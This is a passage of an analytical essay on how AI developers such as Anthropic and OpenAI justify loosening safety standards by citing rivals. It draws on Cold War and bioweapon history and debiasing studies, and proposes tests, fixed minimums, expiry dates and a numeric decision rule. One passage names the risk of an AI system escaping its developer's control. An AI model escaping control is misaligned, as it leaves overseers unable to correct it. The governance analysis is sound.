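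Competitors in one country can also share a regulator, which wartime enemies cannot. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. The argument about China is closer to the weapons cases, because no regulator covers both countries. A company that wants to relax a safeguard because of China needs evidence about Chinese developers, not about a careless American competitor.

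Historians know how the weapons cases turned out, but nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's forecast was right. A test is therefore more useful to a developer if it can apply the test before anyone knows the truth about the rival. The five questions below are about how people treated their evidence and their own decisions. A bad answer doesn't prove a belief false, because in the corruption game the people with a motive to distrust others were often nearly right.

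### Would the same evidence count in the other direction?

In 1942 Arthur Compton raised the alarm about a German bomb without any intelligence to support it, but in 1944 General Groves wanted an innocent explanation for every sign of danger before the Allies relaxed. Groves could at least argue that missing a real bomb would be far worse than a false alarm.

An AI developer can't easily use this defence. It may let the rival release a dangerous system first if it wrongly believes the rival is careful, or release one itself if it wrongly believes the rival is reckless. Both mistakes could end in catastrophe, so there is no obvious reason to demand less proof before loosening a standard than before tightening one.

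Anthropic's policy does badly here. It would oblige the company to delay only on "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, yet a forecast was enough for the company to withdraw its promise to pause. A forecast that competitors would probably become more careful would not have obliged it to do anything. OpenAI does better, at least on paper. Section 4.3 of its policy requires rigorous confirmation before it lowers a safeguard because of a rival, while it acted on less when it slowed its own work in August 2026, partly because of "preliminary evidence" about its model Astra.

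Psychologists have tested a version of this question as a remedy for bias. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite: a corrective strategy for social judgement*, ran two experiments with 150 people. In one, people judged new evidence on a social issue they already had opinions about. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more, both here and in the other experiment, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias.

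Listing counterarguments may help experts as well. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number they had been given were less influenced by it. If an executive opens a meeting by putting a rival's hazard at 20%, colleagues could list reasons it might be too high before giving their own figures.

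These experiments are limited because the participants did not stand to make a fortune from one of the answers. Considering the opposite also only helps people weigh the evidence they have, and the main problem in judging a rival's safeguards is that so little evidence exists. A team could also go through the exercise for show. That would be harder if the developer wrote down what evidence would make it tighten its standard before looking at any evidence for loosening it.

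### Is there a written condition that restores the old standard?

The Air Force had no rule about when armed bombers should stop flying. If the original order had said that the flights would end when the estimated number of Soviet launchers fell below 50, the September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 would have meant that the Air Force had to end them or argue openly that it had another reason to continue. A good rule would also have taken into account the other American weapons that could survive an attack, so that the flights did not restart automatically when the Soviet force grew.

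OpenAI's competitor clause has requirements for lowering a safeguard but none for restoring it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. A failure in its own system would trigger that review, but it would not be triggered if a rival fixed the problem that had justified lowering the safeguard.

Anthropic has written down when its competitors' behaviour would oblige it to delay, but a single secretive competitor is enough to free it from having to match the careful ones. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but outsiders could not tell whether that condition had been met, because it is a belief inside the company.

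### When the first reason fails, is the decision taken again?

People who find a new reason to continue after the old one has failed may still be acting in good faith. Ending the war with Japan, for example, was a serious reason to finish the atomic bomb. The test is whether anyone weighed the new reason against all the project's downsides, as if the work had not already begun.

In March 1945, Groves and the undersecretary of war discussed Germany's defeat, but both were already committed to the project. Robert Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos came closer to a fresh decision. It produced a new reason to continue, but nobody seems to have met again when part of that reason also stopped applying.

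The leaders of the Soviet biological programme had an even clearer occasion to reconsider. Their own experts toured the American sites in December 1991, and the tour removed the reason for the programme that Soviet scientists had heard for twenty years. Early in 1992, two of the programme's leaders still advised Yeltsin to continue, which suggests that their advice had never depended on that reason.

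When an AI company gives a new reason for keeping a lower safety standard, a useful check is whether that reason would have justified lowering the standard by itself. Suppose a developer relaxes a safeguard because a rival has released a dangerous model, and the rival then withdraws it. If the developer now says that customers have come to rely on the relaxed version, it should have to defend that as a reason to accept the risk, and it would have been a weak reason when the developer relaxed the safeguard.

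### Can anyone score the claim later?

The American missile estimates were badly wrong, but they could be checked, because each agency gave numbers for particular dates and signed its own dissents. The main forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 launchers, and the actual number turned out to be 4. Everyone with access to the estimates could then see who had been wrong, by how much and in which direction.

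Claims about AI rivals are seldom this clear. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had defended dropping the promise to pause by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That claim is about speed, and a fast competitor is not necessarily careless. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. This claim can be roughly tested, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training later in 2026 without a regulator making them do it. The pauses were short, so the claim may still be right about longer ones.

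A developer that sees "a 20% chance of catastrophe" can't score that estimate by waiting to see what happens, but it can score forecasts of smaller things the estimate depends on, such as whether a rival will publish tests of its model's ability to help with biological weapons before its next release. Suppose the developer says there is an 80% chance that the rival will publish nothing, and an outside group says 40%. If the rival does publish, a common way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 because the forecast event didn't happen. The developer gets 0.64 and the outside group 0.16, where lower is better. One result means little, but over twenty such forecasts it would be easy to spot a developer that always expected its rivals to behave worse than they did.

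In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided to publish its own systems' progress on this measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive. If competitors did the same, they could check claims about who was ahead. But perplexity does not measure how well anyone's safeguards work, which is the harder part of judging how dangerous a rival is.

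### Does someone without a stake judge it?

Almost no one without a stake could judge the Soviet claim about American weapons, because by 1990 only four people at the top knew everything about the Soviet programme. The US Air Force briefed other agencies on suspected missile sites but kept the supporting data from the specialists who could have checked it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision under section 4.3.

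Anthropic has written the most detailed rules about who counts as independent. Its outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review must not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. It also says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Because these reviewers examine Anthropic's own risk report, they could say whether its reasoning about competitors is sound, but they would not have seen the competitors' safeguards.

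An organisation that works inside several companies might do better. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI and has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That review did not compare the companies' hazards, though a group with such access could in principle give a range for each company's hazards without revealing the company's secrets. It would need every company's permission to keep coming back, so it would have a small stake in keeping them happy.

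*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research showing that having to justify a decision to someone else can reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse. Accountability helps most when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed and care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to think up better defences.

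The same problem appears outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, attended by staff from real advertising agencies. Being accountable could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

A safety team is in a similar position when it reports to a chief executive who plainly wants to release a model, as is an outside reviewer who arrives after the company has announced the release date. The research suggests bringing in the reviewer before anyone at the company has recommended a decision, and asking about the method before the answer. Most of these studies used judgements much simpler than judging how hazardous an AI system is, so this is sensible advice more than a tested procedure.

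### A minimum that rivals cannot lower, and dates on which permission ends

A developer could keep its beliefs about rivals from weakening some of its safeguards by fixing those safeguards in advance. Anthropic does this for its ASL-3 measures, which it promises to maintain or improve whatever competitors do. OpenAI only requires itself to stay more protective than the rival, so its minimum falls when the rival's safeguards do.

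A fixed minimum shouldn't include every safeguard, because some refusals protect nobody once a rival's dangerous model is free to download. The minimum should cover harms that are at least as likely when rivals are careless, such as a system escaping its developer's control. It should also cover the tests, because a developer that has skipped them no longer knows how dangerous its own model is and can't calculate the break-even.

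A voluntary minimum is weak because the company that set it can rewrite it. Anthropic's once included a promise to pause. A rule shared by all developers would be harder to drop. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". Until such standards exist, a company could at least require a long delay between announcing a lower minimum and using it.

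A temporary exception can also continue simply because nobody acts to end it. An expiry date would restore the relaxed safeguard after, say, six months unless the developer produced fresh evidence about the rival. Anthropic could review its exceptions when it publishes its risk reports, which it already does every three to six months. If the armed bomber flights had needed renewal twice a year, officials would have had to defend them about a dozen times between the lower missile estimate and the crash at Thule.

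An expiry date on a safety exception works only if renewing the exception is harder than letting it lapse. In 1986 the Politburo set an 18-month deadline for destroying its stocks of biological weapons, and officials kept extending it. A developer could make renewal harder by requiring approval from someone who did not sign the original exception.

### METR's open declaration

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR (then called ARC Evals), recommended that developers promise to pause when their protective measures could not keep up with their models. But cautious developers might then slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could increase the risk. METR therefore suggested an exception with unusually demanding terms, before any company had needed one.

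To use the exception, the developer must believe that the risk from others' continued scaling (making their systems more capable) is unacceptably high, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. In some scenarios it may then continue scaling while working with governments on immediate limits on every developer, including itself. It must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is using the exception and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It must describe the catastrophic risks as immediate and say that they come partly from its own systems. It must also keep testing rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

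The companies' own versions are less demanding. OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment and Anthropic would have to admit a significant absolute risk, but neither would have to declare that its work has become unsafe. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 would also have failed METR's terms, because it was based on an expected danger rather than the present one METR required. Holden Karnofsky helped METR frame its 2023 proposal and later led the work on Anthropic's new policy.

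A declaration like METR's would be hard to make. Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026, and its shareholders would not want to hear that its work was no longer safe. This difficulty is useful because a developer that merely wanted to move faster would probably not make the declaration. But it also tempts a developer, as Anthropic's old thresholds did, to find that the risk is still acceptable and so avoid the declaration.

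METR also let the developer judge whether its rivals are too dangerous, requiring only that it "believe" they are. It asked the developer to be open with staff, directors and authorities, but not necessarily with the public. The declaration makes it harder to use a bad excuse quietly, but it needs a separate rule for deciding whether the belief about rivals is well enough supported.

### A decision rule with numbers

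For the developer in the earlier arithmetic, cutting its tests short reduces the total risk only if the rival's hazard is above 14%. The developer estimates that hazard at 20% and wants to cut the tests short.

Suppose a developer may lower its safety standard only if outsiders have also estimated the rival's hazard and the low end of their range is above the break-even of 14%. If their range is 8% to 18%, the developer must keep its standard, because 8% is below 14%.

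| Rival's hazard | Total risk, standard kept | Total risk, standard lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (outsiders' low end) | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 13% (middle of their range) | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 18% (outsiders' high end) | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 20% (developer's estimate) | 11.0% | 10.4% |

The rule can give the wrong answer. If the rival's hazard is actually 18%, keeping the standard is 0.4 percentage points worse than lowering it. Someone who trusted the developer and the outsiders equally might average their estimates of 20% and 13%, get 16.5%, and lower the standard. The rule doesn't allow this averaging because the developer's estimate comes from people who would profit from a high one.

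It also gives the developer a reason to find out more. If the developer showed the outsiders convincing tests of the rival's model, and they narrowed their range to 15–19%, it could go ahead. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, makes outside opinion optional, so a developer that already believes what it wants to believe has little reason to ask for it.

The break-even should be checked as carefully as the rival's hazard, because the developer supplied the figures behind it. If cutting the tests would raise the developer's own hazard to 6%, the break-even is 26%, and even its own estimate of the rival's hazard would not justify the change. Outsiders should estimate the developer's hazard too, and the rule should compare the low end of the estimates for the rival's hazard with the high end of the estimates for the break-even.

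This would still not protect against a mistake that all the outsiders share. In August 1960 even the lowest American forecast of Soviet launchers was twelve times too high. Outsiders who rely on the same rumours about a company will also give too narrow a range, so at least some of them need different evidence.

### Handing the lead to someone worse

A strict rule can let the most dangerous developer take the lead. If the rival's true hazard is 40% and the outsiders don't see it, keeping the standard leaves the total risk at 21.0%, when lowering it would have given 18.4%. The rule is also weakest against the most secretive rivals. If a company hides everything, honest outsiders might put its hazard anywhere from 5% to 60%, and the low end will never pass the break-even, so a reckless developer could benefit from revealing nothing.

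This is a real drawback. The rule could reasonably allow an emergency exception if a government with secret intelligence confirmed the danger, much as Anthropic's first policy did. The exception would expire within weeks, and it would need more than one agency behind it, because intelligence agencies can have interests too, as the Air Force did. The rule forbids only one way of keeping up with a rival. A developer can still hire more people, buy more computing power, improve its security and press for laws that bind the rival.

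The objection also leaves out cases where the developer is wrong about its rivals. In the earlier example, two companies' mistaken beliefs about each other led both to cut their tests and doubled the true risk. The rule would have stopped both if outsiders had put each company's hazard at 1–5%. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on how often developers misjudge their rivals, which nobody has measured.

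Recent events give some idea of what a developer loses by waiting. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the September pause did real competitive harm, and Infobae reports that they cited this to show how hard such decisions are without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but they had been listed for less than two weeks, and one day's price is weak evidence.

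Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, one such delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese developers continued at the same speed. Anthropic could accept one or two such delays, but four to nine would eliminate the lead and make the objection much harder to answer.
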